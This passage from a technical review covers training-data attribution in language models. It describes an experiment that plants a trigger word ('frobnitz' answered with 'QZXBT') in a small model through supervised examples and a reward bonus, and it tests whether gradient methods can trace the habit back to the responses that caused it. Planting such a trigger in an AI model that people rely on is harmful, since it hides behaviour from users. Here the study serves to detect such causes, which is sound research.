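For four sentences from a small model trained on novels, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20 to 100 highest-ranked training passages and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the sentences rose more than when they removed passages chosen by other methods. Four sentences is a small sample, but few other studies have tested such scores by fully retraining a language model. On a model trained on Wikipedia, an ordinary word search was better than their method at finding the single most influential passage,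 with influence measured by taking one extra training step on the chosen passage.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so removing one from training changes what the model generates later. A derivative that holds the recorded responses fixed does not account for this effect.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether gradient scores could at least find a cause he had planted. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples introduced the link, then some early responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus reward. In a similar setup, retraining without the boosted responses weakened the habit in all three runs, while leaving out random responses had no effect, so the boosted responses were a cause of the habit.

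TracIn and similar gradient methods found the boosted responses about as well as ranking by gradient length alone, which makes no reference to "QZXBT". Boosted responses made up 38% to 42% of those the gradient methods ranked highest and 39% to 42% of those ranked highest by length, compared with about 9% by chance. The algorithm learns only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and the bonus created such differences. A long gradient therefore showed only that the model had learned something at that update, not what. A baseline modelled on *A Snapshot of Influence* found none of the boosted responses, because it covered only recent responses and the bonus had applied early.

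Within the period when the model was learning, no method did better than chance. Nautiyal acknowledges that the setup made this almost inevitable, since all the responses in an update shared one gradient. He therefore generated new responses with a saved copy of the model and computed a gradient for each. The scores now separated responses with "QZXBT" from those without it, but so did the average probability the model gave its own words. After he corrected for that, a method based on gradient direction ranked the right response higher in 49%, 62% and 63% of pairs in the three runs. With a fresh set of responses from the second model, the 62% fell to 53%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

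These tests covered only similarity between gradients in one small model. Hypergradients might do better, but a more accurate derivative would not remove the variation between runs. The habit itself appeared in 100%, 40% and 70% of test responses across three runs with identical settings. In all three, the gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone pointed in a similar direction to a target that Nautiyal built from real responses (cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30), but not to one he built by placing the word at the start of a reply. Scoring single words may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, at least for a habit as easy to locate as this one.
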